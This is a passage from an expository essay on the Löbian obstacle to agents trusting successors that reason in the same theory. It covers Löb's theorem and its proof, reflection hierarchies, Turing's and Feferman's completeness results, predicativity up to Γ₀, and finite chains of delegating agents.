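2. D(b) → □(D(b) → G). (A0 acts only when T proves that the act achieves G. This also comes from the code.)
3. So if B, there is an act b that A0 performs and for which T proves D(b) → G. (From lines 1 and 2.)
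4. □(D(b) → G) → (D(b) → G). **(Whatever A0 proves about its act is true.)**
5. So if B, there is an act b that A0 performs and that achieves G. (From lines 3 and 4.)
6. B → G. (From line 5.)

Line 4 is the only step that concludes a statement is true because T proves it. It is an instance of the reflection principle for T, and A1 needs it for every act that A0 might choose. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 4 for a particular act only if T already proves D(b) → G for that act. A1 would therefore need a separate proof for each of A0's possible acts, which is the work that A0 was supposed to save A1 from doing.

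This is the Löbian obstacle. A1 could prove line 4 if its own theory were stronger than A0's, but then each successor would have to be weaker than its builder. The obstacle also arises when A0 is A1's future self, so an agent can't prove line 4 when it asks whether leaving itself switched on would achieve G.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Gödel had shown that a consistent theory can't prove a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, but this didn't settle Henkin's question. Löb's *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) showed that the theory does prove Henkin's sentence. An earlier version of the paper dealt only with that sentence, and a referee suggested the general theorem.

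The proof resembles a paradox that Löb also describes. Consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Paris is on the Danube." Suppose it is true. Then its condition is met, so Paris is on the Danube. We have shown that if the sentence is true, then Paris is on the Danube. This is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true, and therefore Paris is on the Danube.

Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable", which T can express. It relies on three conditions, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* sets out for any sentences φ and ψ:

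- **P1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. T can check the proof.
- **P2.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Anyone with proofs of φ → ψ and φ can put one after the other and add ψ as a last line.
- **P3.** T proves □φ → □□φ. This is P1 again, but as something that T itself can prove. For PA, the details take about a dozen pages.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Let s(x) be the code of the sentence we get by taking the formula with code x and writing the number x in its blank. The formula "if T proves the sentence with code s(x), then φ" has x as its blank. Let k be its code. Writing k in the blank gives "if T proves the sentence with code s(k), then φ". Call this sentence L. By the definition of s, s(k) is the code of L itself. The construction can be carried out in T, so T proves L ↔ (□L → φ).

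Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | One half of what L says |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | P1 applied to line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | P2 applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | P2 applied to the right-hand side of line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | P3 |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | The supposition |
| 8 | □L → φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
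| 9 | L | Line 8 is what L says |
| 10 | □L | P1 applied to line 9 |
| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

So T proves φ. The first six lines hold for any φ, true or false, and the trust comes in only at line 7. If T could prove line 7 for every sentence, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. T proves that his sentence H is equivalent to □H, so it proves □H → H, and therefore H. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a use of the theorem in game theory. A program called FairBot cooperates with another program if it finds a proof in PA that the other will cooperate. When two copies of FairBot meet, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and they do. The way the programs work guarantees that if "both cooperate" is provable, it is true. A1 has no such guarantee for the claim that the greenhouse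 will stay warm.

One might try to avoid the theorem by changing what the box means. Let □′φ mean that T has a proof of φ and that no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. If T is consistent, □′φ is true exactly when T proves φ. But T can prove ¬□′(0 = 1). It has a proof that 0 ≠ 1, and it can check that none of the finitely many smaller numbers codes a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 would therefore have a larger code, so it wouldn't make □′(0 = 1) true.

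This doesn't help A1 much, because A1 needs □′φ → φ in general, and consistency is only one instance. If T is consistent, □′ satisfies P1, and T can't prove every instance for a box that satisfies P1. There is a sentence γ that T proves equivalent to ¬□′γ. If T proved □′γ → γ, it would also prove □′γ → ¬□′γ, and hence ¬□′γ. It would then prove γ, which is equivalent to ¬□′γ, and by P1 it would also prove □′γ, making T inconsistent.

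The same obstacle arises outside arithmetic. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, reads the box as "the agent believes". Löb's theorem then applies to any agent that believes what its logic proves, draws the consequences of its beliefs, believes that it has the beliefs it has, and can consider sentences like L. If such an agent believes that its beliefs are consistent, it ends up believing a contradiction. The usual logic of belief includes all of these assumptions except the self-referential sentences, and adding those makes it inconsistent. Ahrenbach argues that they belong in any logic of human-like reasoning, and that one of the other assumptions must be dropped. People might avoid the contradiction because they often have beliefs they haven't noticed, but an agent that can read its own code is less likely to avoid it that way.

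### Trust in proofs not yet seen

If someone shows A1 a proof in T, it checks the lines, accepts the conclusion and acts on it. It does this with every valid proof, but it can't prove the general statement that whatever T proves is true.

The general statement covers more proofs than A1 will ever see. The difficult instances concern sentences that T doesn't prove. If φ is "the greenhouse is on the Moon" and T can refute φ, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T has no proof of φ. A1 can check any proof it is given, but checking proofs one at a time can't show that no proof of φ exists.

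People who accept a theory also seem committed to the general statement. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* derives the uniform version of that commitment from two general principles about what accepting a theory involves. But adding the statement to T would only move A1 to T+1, which has the same difficulty.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff list four things they want from a solution.

- **Indefinitely tiling trust:** an agent can approve a successor, which can approve another, and so on without end, and their theories never fall below some fixed strength.
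- **Reflectively coherent quantified belief:** if an agent proves that T proves φ(n) for every number n, it can also prove that φ(n) holds for every n.
- **Reflective trust:** an agent that knows it could prove φ can rely on φ without first producing the proof.
- **Naturalistic trust:** an agent can rely on the conclusions of a sound reasoner that it finds in its environment, such as a machine it has built.

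### Could the agent simply act on its proofs?

One objection is that an agent doesn't need to prove itself sound. It can just act on its proofs, as a chess program plays by its rules without containing a statement that they are the right ones. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* defends a view of this kind. It argues that no agent can justify its reasoning from first principles, so every agent has to rely on a background belief that its logic fits the world. That belief stays outside the logic, where Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and it covers other agents' proofs as well as the agent's own.

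In the discussion below the essay, a commenter asks what the agent does with this belief. If the belief doesn't affect the agent's choices, the agent is the same as A1 and still won't build A0. If it does affect them, it can be written as an axiom that the original logic is sound, and the agent then relies on a larger logic that it can't prove sound. The essay's author suggests that both agents could have the larger logic but accept only proofs in the smaller one. The commenter replies that this restates the obstacle, because the agent still endorses less than it relies on. The commenter seems to be right, because a habit of acting on proofs is enough once there is a proof to act on, but A1 has to decide about A0 before A0 has proved anything.

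The objection is more plausible for an agent that never hands over control, but even that agent has a problem. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine M that is allowed to perform some act only after it has proved a sentence A. Suppose M builds an assistant that also reasons in T, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M now knows □A, but it can't infer A, so it isn't allowed to act. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

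M can have the same problem without an assistant. It might find a short proof that a proof of A exists, even though the proof of A itself is too long for any computer to write out. M then knows that A is provable but never gets permission to act.

A simple remedy in both cases is to let □A license whatever A licenses. The designers of M can adopt this rule because they trust T, even though M can't prove that T is sound. So the objection is partly right, because a designer can sometimes build trust into the rule for acting instead of into the axioms.

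The remedy fails in Weaver's other two cases. In one, M may open a valve once it has proved that the pressure is safe at every future step, written ∀n A(n). The new rule would let M open the valve if it proved □∀n A(n), which says that T proves the whole statement. But M can prove only ∀n □A(n), which says that T proves each instance.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff hoped for a theory that would let M go from ∀n □A(n) to ∀n A(n), which is their second requirement. Weaver proves that this is impossible in general for any consistent theory T that contains PA and whose axioms a computer can list. Let A(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T". If n doesn't code such a proof, a finite check shows this, so T proves A(n). If n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves ∀n □A(n). If T also proved ∀n A(n), it would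 prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The second requirement therefore can't be met as stated, although a rule for acting might still treat the two statements alike.

In the last case, which Weaver credits to Cameron Freer, M proves "A, or T proves A". Under the new rule, proving either half alone would permit the act, but M has proved only that at least one of them holds, so the rule doesn't permit it. A predicate for truth in T's language would let M derive A, but M would then be working in a larger theory with proofs that the predicate doesn't cover.

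More generous rules can go badly wrong. M might ignore every "it is provable that" in a sentence when deciding whether it permits an act. But PA proves that if it can prove its own consistency, then it can prove 0 = 1. Without the two mentions of provability, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent. Another tempting rule approves an act if the act is safe or if T proves that it is approved:

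Approved ↔ (Safe ∨ □Approved).

T can prove that an act is approved without a proof that it is safe, even though the definition seems to require one eventually. T proves □Approved → Approved directly from the definition, so by Löb's theorem T proves that the act is approved. The same argument works for any act, so M would also have permission to do something harmful, such as setting fire to the greenhouse.

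Even a rule that handled all of Weaver's cases would not solve the problem of A0. Weaver distinguishes permission to perform one act from permission to delegate. If A0 only proves theorems and A1 performs the acts, A1 can wait for A0 to report each theorem, then act on it under the rule that lets □A license whatever A licenses. A machine that modifies itself could then rewrite the parts that search for proofs but would have to leave the parts that act unchanged. This restriction is useful, but it keeps the old agent in charge of every act.

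For A0 to act by itself, A1 has to approve all of A0's future judgements at once. A1 might accept a proof that building A0 makes G provable, instead of a proof that it makes G true. But A0 would follow the same relaxed rule and act once it had proved that its act makes G provable. A1 could then conclude only that T proves that G is provable, which is one step further from G than its rule allows. Allowing two steps wouldn't help, because A0 would follow the new rule too, and A1's conclusion would be three steps from G.

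## What does each added level of trust buy?

A1 can't prove the reflection principle for its own theory T, but a designer who trusts T can add that principle as an axiom. A1 then reasons in the stronger theory T+1 and can approve any successor that reasons in T. It still can't approve one that reasons in T+1, so the designer might add the reflection principle for T+1 as well, and so on. If each agent hands over only to a successor it can prove sound, each successor reasons in a weaker theory than the agent before it, so it matters how strong a theory the designer can give the first agent.

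Alan Turing studied this climb in his doctoral dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (Turing, 1938), published the following year. He divided mathematical reasoning into intuition, by which we make spontaneous judgements, and ingenuity, by which we arrange the steps of an argument so that the remaining judgements are hard to doubt. Gödel's theorem implies that no fixed set of rules can fully replace intuition. Turing hoped to confine intuition to one kind of judgement, recognising that a formula stands for an ordinal, and to leave everything else to mechanical rules.

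### The levels

Logicians can build the levels T+1, T+2, T+ω and beyond from different principles. The weakest version adds only a consistency statement at each step, so T+1 is T with Con(T) as a new axiom, and T+(ω+1) is T+ω with Con(T+ω). Levels with no immediate predecessor, such as T+ω and T+(ω+ω), combine everything below them. If T is sound, so is every level, and by Gödel's second theorem no level can prove the consistency statement that the next one adds.

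In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman studied the version that adds uniform reflection at each step instead.

### What one level adds to arithmetic

Goodstein's theorem shows the difference between the two versions. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with its exponents also in base 2, so 4 is 2². Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term, 3³ − 1 = 26. The next step writes 26 in base 3, changes every 3 to a 4, and subtracts 1. The sequence continues in this way, with the base increasing by 1 at each step.

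| Base | Term | Written in that base | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The terms keep growing for a very long time, but the sequence reaches 0 after a number of steps with more than 120 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence ends. The usual proof, which *On inverse Goodstein sequences* (2023) summarises, replaces the base with ω, as in the last column. The ordinal ω² is the first after ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on, and ω^ω is the first after ω, ω², ω³ and so on. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers it. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so the Goodstein sequence must end.

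All the ordinals in this proof lie below ε₀, the first ordinal after ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. PA can prove induction up to any particular ordinal below ε₀, which is enough to show that the sequence from any particular starting number ends. It can't prove induction up to ε₀ itself. *Goodstein revisited* (2014) gives an elementary proof of Kirby and Paris's result that PA can't prove Goodstein's theorem either. If PA could prove the theorem, it could also rule out a large class of endless descents below ε₀, which it is known to be unable to do.

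Let E(m) be "the sequence that starts at m reaches 0". One level of uniform reflection closes the gap as follows.

1. For each number m, PA proves E(m).
2. PA can also prove that it does so, because a simple recipe turns any m into a proof of E(m). So PA proves ∀m □E(m).
3. Uniform reflection supplies ∀m(□E(m) → E(m)).
4. PA+1 therefore proves ∀m E(m), which is Goodstein's theorem.

This is the step from "provable in each case" to "true in every case" that Weaver's machine M couldn't take when it had to establish that a pressure would always be safe. A small part of the reflection principle is enough for this step. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) covers a wider class of Goodstein sequences, in which the base may grow according to other simple rules. It records that, given PA, the claim that they all end is equivalent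 to 1-consistency, which says that whenever PA proves that some number passes a mechanical check, some number really does.

Adding local reflection never proves Goodstein's theorem, however many times one repeats it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* explains why. Each instance has the form □φ → φ, where □φ means that the level below proves φ. If that level does prove φ, the instance adds nothing. If it doesn't, then "no number codes a proof of φ" is true, and it implies the instance. So everything provable in this hierarchy follows from PA together with true statements of the form "for every n, P(n)", where a machine can check P(n) for any given n. PA can't prove Goodstein's theorem even with these statements, because Goodstein sequences take longer to end than any computation that PA could then prove ends.

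### Measuring the gain

Logicians measure the strength of a theory by its proof-theoretic ordinal, which for theories like these is the first ordinal up to which the theory can't prove induction. For PA it is ε₀. Let ε₁ be the first ordinal larger than all of ε₀+1, ω^(ε₀+1), ω^(ω^(ε₀+1)) and so on, and define ε₂, ε₃ and the rest in the same way. With uniform reflection and the standard ordinal notation, the hierarchy looks like this.

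| Theory | Times the agent's designer adds reflection | Proof-theoretic ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| PA | 0 | ε₀ |
| PA+1 | 1 | ε₁ |
| PA+2 | 2 | ε₂ |
| PA+ω | once for every whole number | ε_ω |
| PA+α | α | ε_α |

Adding consistency statements leaves the ordinal at ε₀. A designer who adds Con(PA), then Con(PA+1) and so on lets the agent prove new theorems at every step, but doesn't help it prove that processes like Goodstein's terminate.

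### Turing's completeness theorem

Each level is a theory whose axioms a computer can list, so by Gödel's theorem no single level proves every truth of arithmetic. Turing asked whether every truth might still be provable at some level. For one class of statements, every truth is provable at a surprisingly low level.

The proof depends on how a computer represents infinite ordinals. In Stephen Kleene's system, each whole number has one notation. A notation for an ordinal such as ω is a program that lists notations for smaller ordinals in increasing order. Many programs list 0, 1, 2 and so on, so ω has many notations.

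Turing used Fermat's last theorem as an example, which nobody had proved in 1938. It says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A machine can check any single case, so this is a statement of the form "for every n, a checkable fact". Call it θ. Let P be a program that, on input n, checks the first n cases. If it finds no counterexample, it outputs the notation for level n. If it finds one, it outputs the level just above the one that P itself names. (A program can refer to its own code, much as the sentence L did in the proof of Löb's theorem.)

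Let T_P be the theory that combines all the levels P lists, and let T_P+1 be T_P with the axiom Con(T_P). If θ is true, P lists 0, 1, 2 and so on forever, so it is a notation for ω, and T_P+1 stands at level ω+1. That theory proves θ:

1. Suppose θ is false. Then P eventually lists the level of T_P+1.
2. T_P therefore contains everything in T_P+1, including Con(T_P).
3. So T_P proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.
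4. But Con(T_P) is an axiom of T_P+1. So θ is true.

The argument works for every true statement of this form, but it doesn't use the infinitely many consistency statements below level ω. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an odd description of PA would work equally well. Let PA′ have all the axioms of PA, and also 0 = 1 if θ has a counterexample. If θ is true, PA′ has exactly the same axioms as PA. Yet Con(PA′) immediately implies θ, because a counterexample would make PA′ inconsistent. Level ω matters only because it is the first level in Kleene's system that allows a description like this.

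Turing saw the problem and wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value", since anyone who accepts the notation has already assumed that Fermat's last theorem is true. Turing had also hoped to measure a theorem's depth by the ordinal needed to prove it. This fails too, because different notations for the same ordinal can give different theories. If all notations for ω+1 gave the same theory, that theory would prove every true statement of the form "for every n, P(n)", where each P(n) can be checked by computation. No consistent theory that extends PA and has a computable list of axioms can do that.

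### Feferman's theorem and a simpler proof

Turing wanted a similar theorem for statements of the form "for every x there is a y", such as Goodstein's. Local reflection can't provide one, for the reason given above. Feferman showed that with uniform reflection, every true statement of arithmetic is provable at some level of the hierarchy that starts from PA. His proof placed all of them below level ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

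That proof is notoriously difficult. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2025), in *Feferman's Completeness Theorem*, give a simpler one in three steps.

The first step is to construct, for any statement φ, a computable ordering L that has no endless descent exactly when φ is true. If φ is false, some function supplies all the numbers needed to refute it. A program can list finite beginnings of possible functions and discard those that have already failed. L orders the rest, placing each beginning below the shorter ones it extends. If φ is false, the beginnings of a successful function therefore form an endless descent. If φ is true, every possible function fails after finitely many steps, so L has no endless descent.

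Second, adding induction along L to PA is enough to prove φ.

Third, adding uniform reflection at each position of L, and once more at a new position on top, is enough to prove induction along L. If the theory at some position can prove that induction up to each lower position is provable in a theory further down, uniform reflection lets it conclude that induction holds up to all of those positions. The proof assumes that the claim it is trying to establish is provable. Löb's theorem, which stopped A1 from trusting itself, permits this assumption because PA can show that if the claim is provable, it is true.

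Pakhomov and colleagues also find how many levels are needed, which depends on how often a statement alternates between "for all" and "there is". In Kleene's system, level ω+1 is enough for statements with a single "for all", as in Turing's theorem. Level ω²+1 is enough for three alternating blocks that begin with "for all", and level ω³+1 is enough for five such blocks. Every arithmetical truth therefore appears at some level below ω^ω, and no smaller bound covers them all.

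This ordinal is strangely small. It lies far below ε₀, and PA can prove induction up to ω^ω in the usual notation. An agent that climbed to ω^ω using only that notation would reach a single theory that leaves many truths unproved. Proving the rest requires unusual notations, so Pakhomov and colleagues regard the bound as a negative result. It shows that the number of levels doesn't measure a statement's strength unless only natural notations are allowed.

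### The notation hides the answer

An agent might consider moving to T_P+1 to find out whether θ is true. It first has to know that P is a genuine notation, which means already knowing θ, the statement that P will never find a counterexample.

Watching P run can't establish that it is a notation for ω. Let θ be the false statement that no positive whole number is divisible by every whole number from 1 to 40. The first counterexample is 5,342,931,457,063,200, so P outputs exactly what a genuine notation for ω would for more than five quadrillion inputs. An agent that became convinced P was genuine after the first trillion and adopted T_P+1 would have an inconsistent theory, which proves θ and every other statement. Turing's construction produces a theory that proves θ whether θ is true or false, so the existence of such a theory is no evidence for θ.

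The same problem affects Feferman's theorem. Someone who knows that L has no endless descent can conclude that φ is true, but L is constructed so that it has no endless descent exactly when φ is true. No general test can separate genuine notations from false ones. *Truth and Turing* calls the apparent insight into mathematical knowledge illusory and traces it to the complexity of the set of genuine notations, which is harder to decide than any question of arithmetic.

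So a designer can't build an agent that reaches all arithmetical truth by telling it to keep adding levels of trust. The instruction doesn't specify which notation to use next, and in the cases that matter, choosing the right one is as hard as answering the original question.

### Climbing only where it is safe

A natural repair is to let the agent use a new level only after it has proved, at a level it already has, that the notation for the new level is genuine. Logicians call the result an autonomous progression, an idea Georg Kreisel proposed. This blocks Turing's trick, because an agent that can't yet prove θ can't prove that P is a notation for ω.

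There is a limit to how high the agent can go. In the hierarchy based on PA, level α lets the agent prove induction up to any ordinal below ε_α. Starting from PA, it can use any level below ε₀, and these levels let it prove induction for much larger ordinals, which give it access to higher levels. It stops at the first α for which ε_α = α, because the levels below α prove induction only for ordinals below α, so none of them permits the step to α.

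Kreisel had a richer setting in mind, with variables for sets of numbers as well as numbers. He wanted to describe predicative mathematics, which avoids a certain kind of circular definition. Crosilla's *Predicativity and Feferman* calls a definition impredicative if it refers to a totality that contains the thing being defined. For example, a natural number can be defined as something that has every property that 0 has and that passes from each number to the next. This is impredicative because being a natural number is itself one of those properties. The kind of predicativism at issue takes the natural numbers as given and allows only sets built up from them.

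In this setting, each round of the climb goes much further, as measured by the Veblen functions φ_α. φ₀(β) is ω^β. φ₁ lists the ordinals that φ₀ leaves unchanged, which are ε₀, ε₁ and so on. φ₂ lists those that φ₁ leaves unchanged, and each later function lists the ordinals that all the earlier ones leave unchanged. Let γ₁ = ε₀ and γₙ₊₁ = φ_(γₙ)(0). An agent that has reached γₙ can prove that γₙ₊₁ is well-ordered, meaning that every descent from it ends, and can then move up to it. The first ordinal after all the γₙ is Γ₀. Feferman and Kurt Schütte showed independently in the 1960s that no finite number of these moves reaches it. Most logicians have since taken Γ₀ to be the limit of predicative reasoning, as *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis* (2018) does.

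### Should the agent see past its own limit?

In *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* (2005), Weaver objected that an agent able to make all of these moves should also be able to pass Γ₀. Weaver points out that the argument from γₙ to γₙ₊₁ is essentially the same every time, so someone who understands ordinary induction should conclude that every γₙ is well-ordered. It follows that Γ₀ is too, because the first step down from Γ₀ lands below some γₙ, and every descent from there ends.

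The disagreement turns on the difference between a rule and a general statement. Write S_a for the theory at the level with notation a. The agent uses this rule:

from "a is a genuine notation" and "S_a proves φ", infer φ.

An agent with only the rule can prove that each ordinal below Γ₀ is well-ordered, but not that Γ₀ itself is. An agent that also accepts the statement "for every a, if a is a genuine notation, then whatever S_a proves is true" can prove that Γ₀ is well-ordered. Weaver asks why anyone would accept the inference in every case but reject the statement.

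Kreisel first answered that the general statement involves the concept of predicative proof, which isn't part of predicative mathematics. Weaver replies that each use of the rule involves the same concept. Kreisel also suggested that later proofs use sets that don't yet exist at earlier stages, so nobody can survey the whole series in advance. But then it is hard to see how the agent reaches even level ω, which requires accepting infinitely many earlier stages without constructing them one by one.

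Friedman (2006), in *Weaver's error?*, gives the better answer that acting under a rule is different from accepting that the rule is valid. Feferman described from outside what a predicativist would do, which doesn't imply that the predicativist could give the same description.

Friedman's distinction fits a machine well. A program can apply the rule whenever its conditions hold without having the general statement among its axioms, and Γ₀ is then the correct limit for that program. But an agent that can read its own code will find the rule there and may ask whether to accept the general statement. It can't prove the statement, because that would take it past Γ₀. If it adopts the statement anyway, it has a stronger theory with another reflection principle that it can't prove. So Weaver seems right that a reflective agent has a reason to go further, but going further doesn't bring it to a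 level where it could certify itself.

Weaver (2018), in *Predicative well-ordering*, also argues that the standard account allows the agent too much. The paper distinguishes two kinds of induction along an ordering. By induction for sets, a *set* contains every position if it contains each position whenever it contains all the earlier ones. Induction for predicates extends this to any *property* that the language can express. The agent proves the first kind, but to trust the theory at a new level it needs the second, applied to the property "the theory at this level is sound". Most mathematicians would get from the first to the second by forming the set of all positions with that property, but a predicativist doesn't accept that this set must exist. If Weaver is right, the agent hasn't fully checked even the levels below Γ₀, because every move up uses an inference that its own principles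 don't justify.

Feferman wrote a detailed reply to the 2005 paper. In a mailing-list post, *Feferman-Schutte*, Weaver reported that the reply didn't directly answer the objection about rules and general statements, and that Feferman seemed to think later systems had superseded autonomous progressions. Those later systems also stop at Γ₀. In *Poincaré–Weyl's Predicativity* (2024), Avron sides with Weaver and develops a set theory, intended to be predicative, that can define Γ₀ and much larger ordinals. *Hierarchies of Tarskian truth predicates* (2022) describes a hierarchy of truth predicates that reaches every ordinal below Γ₀, and one further step goes beyond Γ₀. Weaver allows that predicative reasoning may have no exact limit.

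### Does accepting a theory commit anyone to trusting it?

Each step up the hierarchy assumes that someone who accepts T should also accept its reflection principle. *Truth and Turing* appeals to this intuition by asking who would work in PA if they believed that Con(PA) was false. But someone can avoid believing that PA is inconsistent without accepting that everything it proves is true.

*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* presents an argument that would bridge the gap. For any particular number y, T proves "if y codes a proof of φ, then φ". If y does code such a proof, T proves φ, and if it doesn't, T proves that it doesn't. Adding all of these statements to T's axioms therefore doesn't change what T proves. The argument's first principle, invariance, implies that the new axioms carry the same commitments as the old ones. The second, reflection, is roughly that accepting every instance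 of a general statement in this way commits a person to the general statement. Together they give "for every y, if y codes a proof of φ, then φ", and the same argument for formulas with a blank gives uniform reflection.

The first principle, invariance, is plausible only if the person can verify that the two lists of axioms are equivalent. PA′ has the same axioms as PA if Fermat's last theorem is true, but in 1938 someone who accepted PA wasn't committed to the consistency of PA′. The second principle goes from each case to all cases, a step that a cautious reasoner declines to take. The argument may help people see what they already believe, but it gives someone who accepts only the individual cases little reason to change.

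Another approach holds that a reasoner may have trust without first justifying it. Brocci and Leigh (2026), in *Minimising disquotational truth*, discuss a proposal by Fischer, Horsten and Nicolai that builds on the philosopher Crispin Wright's idea of entitlement. A scientist looking through a microscope is entitled to rely on their eyesight without testing it first, because any test would rest on assumptions that are no more secure. But it would make little sense to form beliefs from what they see while remaining neutral about whether their eyes work. On this proposal, a theory is trustworthy only if it is consistent with its own reflection principles, but it doesn't have to prove them.

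Some consistent theories fail this test. PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves that it proves 0 = 1, so adding reflection would let it prove 0 = 1. The Friedman–Sheard theory of truth also fails. For some property, it proves that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on for each number, but it also proves that some number lacks it. Adding reflection turns this into a contradiction.

Fischer, Horsten and Nicolai then extend a theory that passes the test with a hierarchy of reflection principles, which stops yielding new theorems at Γ₀. Brocci and Leigh object that adding the same principles to PA would give essentially the same arithmetic, so the added strength comes from the principles and not from the notion of truth that was supposed to justify them. Their own theory allows proofs that loop back on themselves under strict conditions, and it proves as much arithmetic as a standard theory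 whose strength is far beyond Γ₀.

An agent could use the trustworthiness test to reject a theory, by deriving a contradiction from the theory's reflection principles, but it can't use the test to approve its own theory T. If T could prove that it is consistent with its reflection principles, it could also prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent theory can do that.

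## What is lost when an agent hands over to a successor it can prove sound?

An agent that reasons in T+α can prove T+β sound whenever β is smaller than α, because its axioms include the reflection principle for T+β. It can't do this when β is at least α, because T+β would then contain everything in T+α. Proving T+β sound would also prove T+α consistent, and Gödel's second theorem rules out such a proof within T+α. Each handover therefore lowers the ordinal. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so any line of agents in which each proves the next one sound is finite.

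Suppose a designer who trusts PA gives the first agent PA+ω·2, where ω·2 means ω+ω. One possible line of successors looks like this.

| Theory | Handovers so far | First ordinal up to which the agent can't prove induction |
|---|---|---|
| PA+ω·2 | 0 | ε_(ω·2) |
| PA+(ω+5) | 1 | ε_(ω+5) |
| PA+ω | 6 | ε_ω |
| PA+1,000 | 7 | ε_1,000 |
| PA+1 | 1,006 | ε₁ |
| PA | 1,007 | ε₀ |

The first agent could have chosen ω+1,000,000 instead of ω+5, and the agent at PA+ω could have chosen a trillion instead of 1,000. So the line of successors always ends, but nobody can put an upper limit on its length in advance.

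The agent that reasons in PA can still approve a successor that uses induction only for formulas up to some fixed complexity. This line of successors loses parts of PA itself, and it must also end.

### What goes at each step

A handover from PA+(β+1) to PA+β gives up the reflection principle for PA+β, and with it induction up to ε_β. The last handover in the table, from PA+1 to PA, gives up Goodstein's theorem. For example, a heater might switch on only after it finishes a Goodstein sequence starting from the number set on its dial. The agent at PA+1 can prove that the heater will come on at every setting. The agent at PA can prove this for any particular setting, but it can't prove the general statement covering every setting, so it can't approve letting someone else set the dial.

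No real heater works like this, and PA proves nearly all the arithmetic an engineer would need. Losing foresight about successors is probably more serious. An agent at PA+3 can approve a successor at PA+2, which can approve one at PA+1, which can approve one at PA. The agent at PA can't approve another like itself, or even its own future self.

The step down from ω also takes away the ability to put off deciding how many more handovers to allow. An agent at PA+(ω+1) can prove that PA+n is sound for every whole number n at once, so it can build a successor that will choose n later, when it knows how long the job is. That successor, at PA+ω, can prove PA+n sound for any particular n, but it can't prove the general statement. The general statement would imply that PA+ω is consistent, which PA+ω can't prove, because a contradiction in PA+ω would use only finitely many axioms and so would already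 appear in some PA+n. The agent at PA+ω therefore has to choose n when it hands over. If it picks 1,000 and the job needs 1,001 further handovers, its successors can't correct the mistake.

### Starting a billion levels up

One reply to the parable of the predator suggests how an agent could cope with the descent. Suppose the universe will end in a billion steps. With k steps left, the agent takes an act if it can prove in PA+k that the act is good. PA+k proves PA+(k−1) sound, so the agent can always approve the agent it will be one step later. It can also switch to a faster proof search once it has proved that switching would do better. It reaches PA when no steps are left.

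This works and adds no logical risk, because if PA is sound then so is PA+1,000,000,000. A larger number also takes only a few more digits to write. An agent that builds a million successors side by side uses up one level, because only the number of handovers in a row matters. Counting handovers instead of processor steps would be sensible, since a modern processor runs a billion steps in about a second. At one handover a day, a billion levels would last about 2.7 million years.

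The agent needs an upper limit on the number of handovers. If the limit is too low, the agent reaches PA with work left. An agent that will learn the limit before its first handover can start at ω and pick the number then. If it will learn it only later, it can start at ω·2. Its first choice, say ω+5, then sets how many handovers can happen before an agent must choose the final number.

The reply is less satisfying as an answer to the regress. The agent can't check the theory it starts with, however high that theory's level. It also can't prove the soundness of another agent at its own level, so two agents with 500 million levels left can't fully rely on each other's proofs. People usually build successors to be more capable, but here each successor can prove less than its builder.

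### Sequences that never end

So far the agents have used the numbered levels PA+α. A designer could instead pick another sequence of theories, T₀ for the first agent, T₁ for the second and so on. The fact that ordinals can't descend forever doesn't immediately apply to such a sequence.

The sequence can't return to an earlier theory. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) point out in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that if T₀ proved T₁ consistent, T₁ proved T₂ consistent and T₂ proved T₀ consistent, then T₀ could combine these proofs to prove its own consistency.

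But a sequence can go on forever without repeating. Haim Gaifman asked whether a computer could generate one. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently showed that a computer can generate an endless sequence of sound theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, all containing PA, in which each proves the next one consistent. However, PA cannot prove the general statement "for every n, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent" for any such sequence.

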